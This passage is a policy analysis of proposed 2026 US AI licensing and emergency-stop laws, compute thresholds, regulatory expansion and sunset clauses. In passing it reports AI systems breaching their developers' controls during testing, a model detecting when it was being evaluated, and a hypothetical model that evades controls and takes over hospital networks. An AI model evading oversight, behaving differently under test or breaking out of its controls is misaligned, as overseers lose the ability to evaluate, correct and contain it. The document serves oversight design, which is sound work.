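Some advocates would pause before a treaty is in place. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to push hard for an international deal. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The United States could negotiate during the pause only as long as its lead lasted, so it matters a great deal whether that lead is six months or a year. Waiting to impose a halt also carries a risk. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a halt is easiest to enforce while a small number of factories make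 nearly all the advanced chips. Governments that wait for a better moment may find that production has spread to places they cannot monitor.

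## How an AI licensing agency would work

Unlike a moratorium, which stops the whole industry, a licensing agency could refuse one dangerous model and let other work continue. That works only if officials can tell which model to refuse, and most of their information would come from the company applying for the license.

### One model's route to a licence

A hypothetical company earns $4 billion a year, has spent $12 billion on AI over three years and is now training a model called Heron. No American law sets out a complete licensing procedure, so this example combines steps from several proposals. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which relies mainly on reports and inspections but has rules for nearly every stage of a model's life cycle.

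The company trains Heron on 20,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second. At that rate the run passes 10^25 operations on the sixth day and 10^26 in the ninth week. Anthropic's June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) would apply from the lower figure, and the FRONTIER Act applies from the higher one. The Act also counts later fine-tuning, so the company could not avoid coverage by stopping just below the threshold and finishing training afterwards. To apply either threshold, the agency must know how many chips the company used and for how long, and at first its only source for this is the company.

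Thresholds can also miss dangerous developers. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from a regulator that wants to expand, but it also prevents officials from extending the rules to a dangerous model that better training methods have produced with less compute. The Act's heavier duties also apply only to firms with both large AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have to report on its releases and serious accidents, but would not need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap because high spending or high revenue alone is enough to trigger its requirements.

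The law must also say when the company has to apply. Requiring approval before release is the simplest rule, but it ignores the risks before then, when thieves could copy Heron, it could escape its controls, or staff could use it to build its successor. OpenAI had not released the model behind the July breach, which began during a test. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in response, might not have covered that breach because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it applies only to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

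To prevent such cases, an agency would have to approve Heron before the main training run, again before employees used it, and again before customers got it. Each approval adds delay. Before training, there would be no model to test, so officials could judge only the company's plans, security and record.

A serious application would explain what Heron can do, which safeguards restrain it, who might steal it and what the company would do if something went wrong. The applicant would supply nearly all of this evidence and could leave out unfavorable parts. In 2021, for example, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the plane's flight-control software.

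The FRONTIER Act would in practice create a register, although its filing requirement looks like an application. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting one that is complete and accurate. Companies that don't file face a fine of $10,000 a day.

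Next, outside testers examine Heron. They need the model, the company's unedited test results and access to staff who will answer questions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The verifier reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has a week to judge whether the fixes are adequate. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, whereas a test written into the statute would soon go out of date.

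A company that chooses its own examiner may choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act tries to deter leniency by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has passed turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct, so victims could not recover damages from a verifier that was merely careless.

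Even an honest and well-paid tester may learn little about a model. Astra often detected when researchers were testing it, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models behave as they do. Finding that Heron can design a pathogen would be strong evidence against releasing it, but testers who find nothing may have tried the wrong things.

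An official must then decide whether the model's safeguards are adequate. The FRONTIER Act defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose Heron has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The expected loss is 100 lives, so Heron passes if it would help doctors save 200. If the chance is instead one in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives and Heron should fail. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the official's decision would rest largely on judgement.

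Anthropic suggests a way to limit that judgement. The agency could act only if the company had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Because officials could not substitute their own view of the risk, it would be harder for them to punish a company for its politics. But if the company and its evaluator both missed a danger, an official who saw it could not act on it.

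A licensing law must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let through models nobody has examined. If silence counts as refusal, officials can block a model by ignoring the application, without giving reasons a court could review.

Suppose the agency approves Heron. Within weeks, the company gives it new tools and adjusts its training, and customers connect it to their email and payment systems. The agency must then determine whether the model in use is still the one it approved. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification" and leaves officials to write the criteria. If the threshold is too low, even minor updates will require a new report, but if it is too high, Heron could change substantially under its original licence.

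The agency also needs to know about accidents. The Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, while Anthropic's June framework would allow 15 days. Large developers would also send the government a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These reports would not help with incidents the company had failed to notice.

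Finally, suppose that in its eighth month, a verifier finds that Heron can take over hospital networks and evade the company's controls. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order a provisional stop based on a preliminary judgement, without hearing from the company first if there is no time. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to rule. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time. Anyone who defies an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate defiance can bring up to ten years in prison.

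The order could cover only certain users or uses, which matters because hospitals and businesses may depend on Heron by then. It would also apply to later models that the company trained largely on Heron's outputs. But if the company had published Heron's parameters, anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model.

### The case for permission first

Supporters of prior approval argue that outsiders cannot judge how dangerous a model is. A customer can tell whether Heron writes good code but not whether it would help someone make a virus. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI 2026). The coalition wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, because companies decide what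 to reveal when disclosure is voluntary.

But officials also know less than the developer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. This knowledge gap is a good reason to let outsiders examine Heron, but it justifies a veto only if they learn enough from the examination to use the veto sensibly.

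Another argument for approval is that most people at risk are not Heron's customers, so a warning label could not protect them. If a stranger used Heron to start an epidemic, the company's published test results would have helped the victims only if somebody else had the power to act on those results.

The company also could not pay for the damage. Suppose it is worth $200 billion and Heron has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $2 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though everyone else would gain far more than that. Making the company fully liable would not help, because a court could not collect the other $1.8 trillion.

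Compulsory insurance would partly fix this. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want to inspect Heron, charge more for a dangerous design and refuse to cover a reckless one. American nuclear operators must already carry insurance under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which also caps their liability. The nuclear industry's combined cover is about $16 billion, less than a hundredth of the loss in the Heron example. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and one disaster could bankrupt several of them. If the law required insurance and nobody would sell it, insurers would in effect be refusing Heron a licence, with no right of appeal.

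The argument for disclosure is that governments should learn about a danger before they write detailed rules against it. Amodei says Anthropic preferred disclosure laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thinks that time has passed, citing mainly the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

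Disclosure is also easier to enact. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed while those closer to existing industry practice became law. This shows what legislators will accept, perhaps under pressure from the industry, but not that the milder laws are enough.

Some senators have considered a compromise. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts. A company could normally release Heron without waiting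 for permission, but it would need a defence ready in case the government challenged it. This approach suits risks that become visible gradually, but offers much weaker protection against a disaster that happens in a day.

Liability and disclosure seem good enough for most AI harms, such as bad advice, fraud or faulty code, because victims can identify the harm and companies can pay for it. The case for requiring approval before release is strong when the harm would be irreversible, would cost more than the company is worth, and comes from a danger that tests can detect in advance. Help with making biological weapons may meet all three conditions. Loss of control over an AI meets the first two, but tests cannot reliably detect that danger, so an agency required to license models against it would have to refuse nearly all of them or approve them without good evidence.

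### What aviation, drug and nuclear regulation can teach

Amodei thinks AI regulation should resemble the FAA's, with technical tests before release and the power to block or recall models that fail. The FAA approves an aircraft's design after analysis and flight tests, and separately approves the factory's production and each finished aircraft. It can also ground a whole fleet. An AI agency could similarly approve a model's design, separately check what the company actually operates, and take every copy out of service if necessary.

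The FAA can demand a great deal because engineers understand how aircraft fail. They must show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is likely to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which they can calculate from the strength of materials, the failure rates of parts and decades of accident records. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the risk of failure. An aircraft also does one job, and its pilots do not try to make it misbehave, as some of Heron's users would.

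Before a company can sell a drug in the United States, it must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Trials usually start with a few dozen people and expand to hundreds and then thousands, so a harmful drug should do limited damage before anyone notices. An AI agency could copy these stages by letting a company offer Heron to a small group of vetted users, then to businesses, then to everyone.

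However, the FDA approves a fixed substance for particular uses, while Heron would change every few weeks and have millions of uses. Participants in a drug trial also represent later patients reasonably well, but vetted users would reveal little about how a terrorist or a hostile intelligence service would use the model. A model that evades its developer's controls might also harm people who never agreed to take part, whereas a drug cannot leave its trial.

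Speed is another problem. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he fears that AI will produce more good drug candidates than the FDA can handle. He wants faster drug approval but stricter rules for AI, because he thinks AI's own risks are new and move quickly, while drug regulators are too pessimistic about drugs that AI will make safer. But an AI agency would also have to handle a large number of applications. It would need either to review models very quickly or to define narrowly which models need review.

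Nuclear regulation is the strictest precedent for an AI licensing agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the building and operation of reactors and keeps inspectors at the plants. Permanent inspectors would suit AI laboratories better than occasional visits, since much of the danger arises before release. Amodei says that AI may eventually resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stricter rules might then make sense. But inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, and they couldn't detect the copying of an AI model's parameters in a similar way because the original file stays in place.

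The FRONTIER Act borrows more from accounting than from any of these regulators. A company hires a private examiner, the examiner follows professional standards, and the government supervises the examiner. This lets the government use expertise it would struggle to hire. But accountants check figures against rules their profession has refined for over a century, while AI verifiers would have to invent many of their methods as they went along.

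### Who could say no under the 2026 proposals

Of the five main frontier proposals that lawmakers and Anthropic put forward between June and October 2026, only the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly require permission before release. The others rely on plans, audits or emergency orders, although critics often talk as if every American proposal would require such permission.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, is the mildest proposal. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) says the 269-page text would require large developers to write and follow risk plans before releasing new models, and to report serious incidents. It would also establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models within the Commerce Department, and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The center's standards would be voluntary, and Axios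 lists no power to stop a release. The sponsors developed the FRONTIER Act from this draft, and their most important addition is the emergency order.

In the autumn, Anthropic began showing lawmakers its own AI safety bill. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-part framework on October 7. MeriTalk reports that under her framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before releasing a model.

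| Proposal | Who can say no | On what finding | At what stage | Review by a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | No official, on Axios's account | None; developers follow their own risk plans | Plans due before release | No stop order to review |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use or release | Federal court in Washington, after a final order |
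| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Release or use | Judge decides before the stop |
| Cantwell's framework | Not stated | Presumably, failure to meet federal standards | Before release | Not stated |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New cabinet-level agency | Breach of rules it has yet to write; superintelligence | All stages | Not stated in the sponsors' summary |

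The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both stop only extreme dangers, and they use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop Heron at once, and the company must seek relief afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge first. This protects the company better against a hostile or careless official, but the court process could take days while a model is spreading through other people's computers.

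The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company may never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. An official could therefore delay a company's product launch for six weeks without having to defend the decision in court, although a second provisional order against the same activity would require materially different facts.

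A judge reviewing a final order would decide whether the Secretary's decision was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether it was correct. This standard is common in American administrative law and favours the government on technical questions. Anthropic's June framework proposes a better arrangement for emergencies. The government could impose a provisional stop that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials could act immediately, and the company would still get a hearing before a judge.

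Both bills would also take some power away from the government. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try another ground, such as export control. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft has a broader clause that would forbid every other federal department or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an interest in such a clause, since Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But such a clause would also address the fear that a new agency would only add to the powers officials already have.

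Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The comparison seems fair, because Anthropic's draft covers fewer dangers and gives the government a slower way to respond to them. Both cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

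Cantwell's framework comes closer to licensing, because models would have to be audited against federal standards before release. MeriTalk does not say what would happen if a model failed. If failure blocked the release, the auditors would in practice be licensing models, but if the developer could release the model anyway and pay a fine, the audit would be a disclosure rule with penalties.

The Sanders–Casar agency would have by far the widest powers. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise it, but the summary does not give the board a veto or mention appeals of the agency's decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company can usually challenge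 a federal agency's final decision in court even if the agency's own statute doesn't say so. That would help a company whose model the agency had rejected, but not much during the opening pause, when the agency would still be writing the rules.

The federal government would also take over some of the states' authority. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, possibly including the three state frontier laws, but not most rules on how businesses use AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but removed the three-year limit. Anthropic's draft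 would also override some state laws. In its June framework, Anthropic said Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures Anthropic had proposed.

The sponsors can still change most of these terms. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Cantwell could chair the Senate Commerce Committee again in January, which would give the audit plan a better chance. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new Senate majority at 56 to 44, so overriding a Trump veto of a licensing bill would take at least 11 Republican votes.

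## Whether the regulator's reach would keep growing

At first, most of the 2026 bills would cover only a few very large companies. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in September 2026 on the blog Overcoming Bias that the rules could not stay that narrow and still be effective. He sees a real risk that an AI regulator would end up covering most computer software and hardware.

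### Hanson's argument

Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. As the cost falls, more companies and countries can afford to make, buy or rent an AI of any given power. He argues that a regulator that wants to keep the same control over AIs of that power must therefore cover more people every year. It might begin by monitoring specialised chips and data centres, but other hardware would soon be good enough too.

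Hanson also sees no natural line between AI and other software where the expansion would stop. A law could describe the structure that today's strongest models share, but developers might build powerful systems in many other ways, and a definition broad enough to include them all could plausibly cover most programs. He adds that agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology and public opinion stay the same. Finally, many countries would soon need to be under the same rules, which in his view would in effect require a world government, since existing global regulators can do little more than scold or nudge.

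The cost figure measures the price of using AI, which falls much faster than the price of computing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that the price of a given amount of AI output falls by about 98% a year, and the price of a given amount of chip performance by 30%. When a model becomes cheap to use, millions more people use it, but the regulator still has only one developer to supervise. The number of developers depends on the cost of training a model, or of running one that someone else has published. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best published (open-weight) model was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been only six to seven months earlier.

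Hanson probably overstates the need for a world government. The United States has already imposed AI rules on most of the world by controlling the supply of chips. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that the controls began in 2022 with sales to China. By January 2025 they had grown into a system that divided all countries into three tiers, and most countries could import only 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met demanding security conditions. The controls expanded from one rival to most of the world in less than three years, which supports Hanson's prediction that such rules spread. But the Trump administration withdrew the three-tier system four months later, so the expansion was reversible.

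In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) of the AI Futures Project concede much of the point about borders. They want to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, so they need to define which work counts. They call the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect definition and would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, which would widen the rules inside an AI company. But they also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which would keep most ordinary software out. The amount of compute could therefore serve as the border that Hanson says is missing, for as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of it.

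### What falling costs do to a threshold

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on 10^27 operations to train a model that can help design a biological weapon. Suppose also that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of six each year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, and training an equally capable model costs about $4.6 million. If chips also become 30% cheaper each year, it costs about $1.6 million.

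The table compares two rules, with the cost of the largest training run tripling each year and the fall in chip prices left out. The first rule has a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, as in the FRONTIER Act. In this example, a run of that size costs $100 million, which is the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. The second rule covers any run that costs at least a tenth as much as that year's largest.

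| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Operations needed | Covered by the fixed threshold? | Threshold tied to the frontier | Covered by it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10^27 | Yes | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 | $167 million | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes | $300 million | No |
| 2 | $28 million | 2.8 × 10^25 | No | $900 million | No |
| 3 | $4.6 million | 4.6 × 10^24 | No | $2.7 billion | No |

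The fixed threshold stops covering the dangerous model after about 15 months. To keep covering it for three years, officials would have to lower the threshold more than twentyfold. The rule would then apply to anyone with $4.6 million to spend on training, which could include thousands of ordinary software companies and some university laboratories, most of them building nothing dangerous. Hanson predicts this expansion, which could happen even if no official wanted more power.

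The cost depends heavily on the rate of improvement. At Hanson's central rate of tenfold a year, the run would cost $1 million after three years, and his range of rates gives costs from $37 million down to $37,000. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses older and slower rates of 2.8-fold a year for algorithms and 1.4-fold for hardware, which together give about $17 million. A company of modest size could afford the run even at those rates.

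A fixed threshold also catches more models each year, because companies keep spending more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They expected a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to catch a much steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more companies while missing the capability legislators had in mind.

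This has already begun to happen to the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on December 4, 2026, that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. Those models would have fallen below the Act's threshold, though the strongest Claude models may not have. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but also that newer methods could produce an equally good model with a third of that.

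Congress could choose a lower threshold before it passes the bill, but that number would become outdated in the same way. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must update the threshold as the technology changes, as Caputo notes. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, and California's legislators removed a power for the state's attorney general to adjust the coverage of SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The EU can therefore extend its rules to smaller developers if the danger spreads to them, whereas the American measures would need new legislation to do so.

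Another response is to stop relying on compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) answers a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Such a rule would be less likely to become outdated, but the authority would have to see much more of what companies do.

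### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A rule that covers only the strongest models of the day would exempt the $4.6 million developer. Hanson accepts that such a rule might make sense if the only danger is that the most powerful AIs escape control, since those AIs could restrain weaker ones. It makes less sense for biological weapons. A model that can help a terrorist make a virus does not become safer when a better model exists, unless doctors have used the better one to develop a defence.

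His objection to the moving threshold is that it would also expand, because the more it slowed the leaders, the more developers it would have to cover. Suppose the regulator holds the leaders at the level of the original $1 billion model for three years while efficiency keeps improving. Anyone with $4.6 million could then train a model as good as the best in the world, so a rule for the most capable models would cover all of these developers. The objection is strongest against a long moratorium, and it explains why the stricter designs also include measures to slow research on algorithms or stop chip production. An agency that blocked an occasional dangerous release and otherwise let the frontier advance would face much less pressure to expand.

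Gundlach and colleagues think smaller developers may catch up even if nobody restrains the leaders. Each extra unit of compute improves text prediction by less than the one before, so a leader who spends more each year gains a lead that first grows and then shrinks. With *C* as the starting budget in operations and *t* as the number of years, their formula for the lead is roughly:

*lead = 1070 × (3.9^t × C)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14^t × C)^−0.155*

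The first term is the avoidable error of a developer with a constant budget, who benefits only from better algorithms and chips. The second is the avoidable error of a leader whose spending also grows about 3.6-fold each year. Both shrink towards zero, so the difference between them eventually shrinks too. On these assumptions, a developer whose constant budget paid for a leading model in 2019 would be furthest behind in the early to mid-2020s and would then catch up.

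But the formula measures pretraining loss, which can miss differences in capability. In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues also say they are unsure whether their model applies to AI trained with reinforcement learning, and their data on models of different sizes are inconclusive. Smaller developers will probably keep reaching old capabilities cheaply, but it is much less clear whether they will catch up with the leaders.

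### Whether the rules would reach phones and laptops

Hanson's most alarming prediction is that a regulator would have to control ordinary computers. Scott Alexander replies with an estimate from the AI Futures Project's Plan A that training one frontier model without AI chips would require linking about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might barely manage this but could not do it secretly. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. As long as these limits hold, a regulator can leave consumer devices alone.

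The reply weakens as the world makes more devices. Plan A would have governments act if consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, which Astral Codex Ten expects in the mid-2030s on present trends, or earlier if AI sets off an economic boom. Governments could then cap the production of ordinary chips and let manufacturers trade permits, or require designs that cannot train AI. These rules would apply to a few manufacturers instead of billions of owners, so nobody would need a licence to own a laptop, but Hanson would be right that regulation had spread to consumer hardware.

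Better algorithms could weaken the reply much sooner. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would have the same effect as doubling the world's hardware in less than five months. The share of devices needed to reproduce today's best model would fall to 0.8–1.7% after one year and 0.02–0.05% after three, when 230,000 to 460,000 machines out of every billion would be enough. Criminals have secretly hijacked millions of computers at a time, though training a model on such computers over home internet connections is far harder than using them to send spam.

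Plan A limits algorithmic progress, so it would not face the full sixfold rate. But backslashN argues that publishing the research, as Plan A requires, is safe only while governments monitor every group of chips large enough to use the results, and that Kaplan's figures suggest this period will end sooner. The estimate may hold into the 2030s if the aim is to prevent anyone from training a model well beyond today's best, because training one probably takes far more compute. It could fail within two or three years if the aim is to keep unregulated actors from obtaining today's most dangerous AI abilities.

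### Whether agencies expand and survive

Hanson gives no data for the claim that agencies tend to expand. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides an early test because it has been on the books for a little over a year. The bill became narrower as it went through the legislature. According to the same committee analysis, legislators removed compulsory audits and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

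California said the July breach by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Governor Newsom recommended independent testing at every stage of development, along with powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to build its successors (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*).

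Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law yet, but the legislature returns on December 7 and the incoming governor has promised to follow through. Supporters of SB 53 would say that the law was meant to lead to more. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that it was designed to produce evidence for later policy and "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

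The episode supports Hanson's prediction that the regulator's authority would grow more than it supports his explanation. A serious accident prompted the expansion, elected politicians would have to vote for it, and most of it would deepen the state's control over large developers without extending that control to small ones. Hanson also says regulation works best when it responds to concrete examples of things going wrong, and the July breach is one.

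Older regulators have spread to new industries. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways, then extended its authority to oil pipelines in 1906 and to trucks in 1935, when trucks were taking business from the railways. An AI agency might face similar pressure to expand if large developers complained that unregulated small ones were undercutting them. But Congress has also abolished regulators. It closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air fares and routes, at the end of 1984. In 1995 it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and passed its remaining duties to a smaller board.

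Two well-known studies of how often agencies close seem to contradict each other. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, found that of 175 organizations in the US executive branch in 1923, 148 (85%) were still operating in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period. Changes in political control were among the main causes.

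Kaufman started with organizations that had already survived until 1923, and his method could not detect one that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he counted many short-lived ones. His figure is the better guide to new agencies in general, but it includes bodies that a president created and could easily abolish. Lewis later found that agencies designed to be independent of the president last longer, and supporters of an AI agency would probably want that independence to protect it from political interference. Neither study measured whether the surviving agencies gained authority, so neither shows whether agencies expand.

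### Emergency powers and expiry dates

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government from the late nineteenth century, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government expands in a war or depression and then shrinks, but not all the way back to where it would otherwise have been. He called this a ratchet and thought it worked partly because people get used to the new powers. In 1917, for example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for use against Germany, and in 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks.

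Spending data only partly support the ratchet effect. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell back to about 11% by 1948. Higgs replied that budgets don't capture much of the growth, since conscription and price controls cost the government little. That is fair, but it leaves his case dependent on selected historical examples from one country. Government also grew enormously in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so crises cannot be the only cause.

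Countries' responses to the Covid-19 pandemic can be compared because most governments took emergency powers within weeks of one another. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, in *The Bound Executive* (2021), surveyed the legal response in more than 100 countries and found that courts, legislatures or regional governments restrained national leaders in most of them. Their survey covers the early part of the pandemic, so it is better evidence of whether these powers had limits than of whether they ended.

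Many emergency powers adopted during the pandemic did end. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it, and the United States ended its national and public health emergencies in the spring of 2023. Hungary's government, by contrast, repeatedly returned to rule by emergency decree and in 2022 changed the justification from the virus to the war in Ukraine. U.S. officials also used a public health law to expel migrants more than two million times, and continued until May 2023, long after most other restrictions had ended. Emergency powers therefore do not always persist, but officials may find new purposes for them, a risk that would also apply to a power to shut down AI models.

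The British Act had a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. These clauses have a mixed record. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. France gave several counter-terrorism powers an expiry date in 2017, extended them, and made them permanent in 2021. Texas has used sunset reviews to close about 90 state agencies since 1977, but another body took over the work of more than half of them.

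A sunset clause seems to work best when the emergency visibly ends and the legislature must vote to extend the power. It is much less effective when the official who holds the power can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents extended it every year for more than four decades. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order has a similar weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce can keep renewing it without a vote in Congress.

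AI is a harder case than a pandemic because the danger may never visibly end, which is also why Matthew Barnett feared an indefinite pause. If the whole law expired during a deadlock in Congress, even the most dangerous models would lose their safeguards. A narrower clause could let officials lower a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after a year unless Congress approved it. The original rules for the largest developers would stay in force, and legislators would have to vote before the regulator could permanently cover smaller developers.

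## What enforcement would let governments see and stop

Even a regulator that covers only a few developers has to find out who owns large numbers of AI chips, since a company that meant to break the rules would not volunteer the information. How much power this gives a government depends on what it checks. Officials can learn who could train a large model by counting chips, but if they also checked what each chip computes, they could see what millions of people have asked an AI.

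### Tracking chips and their owners

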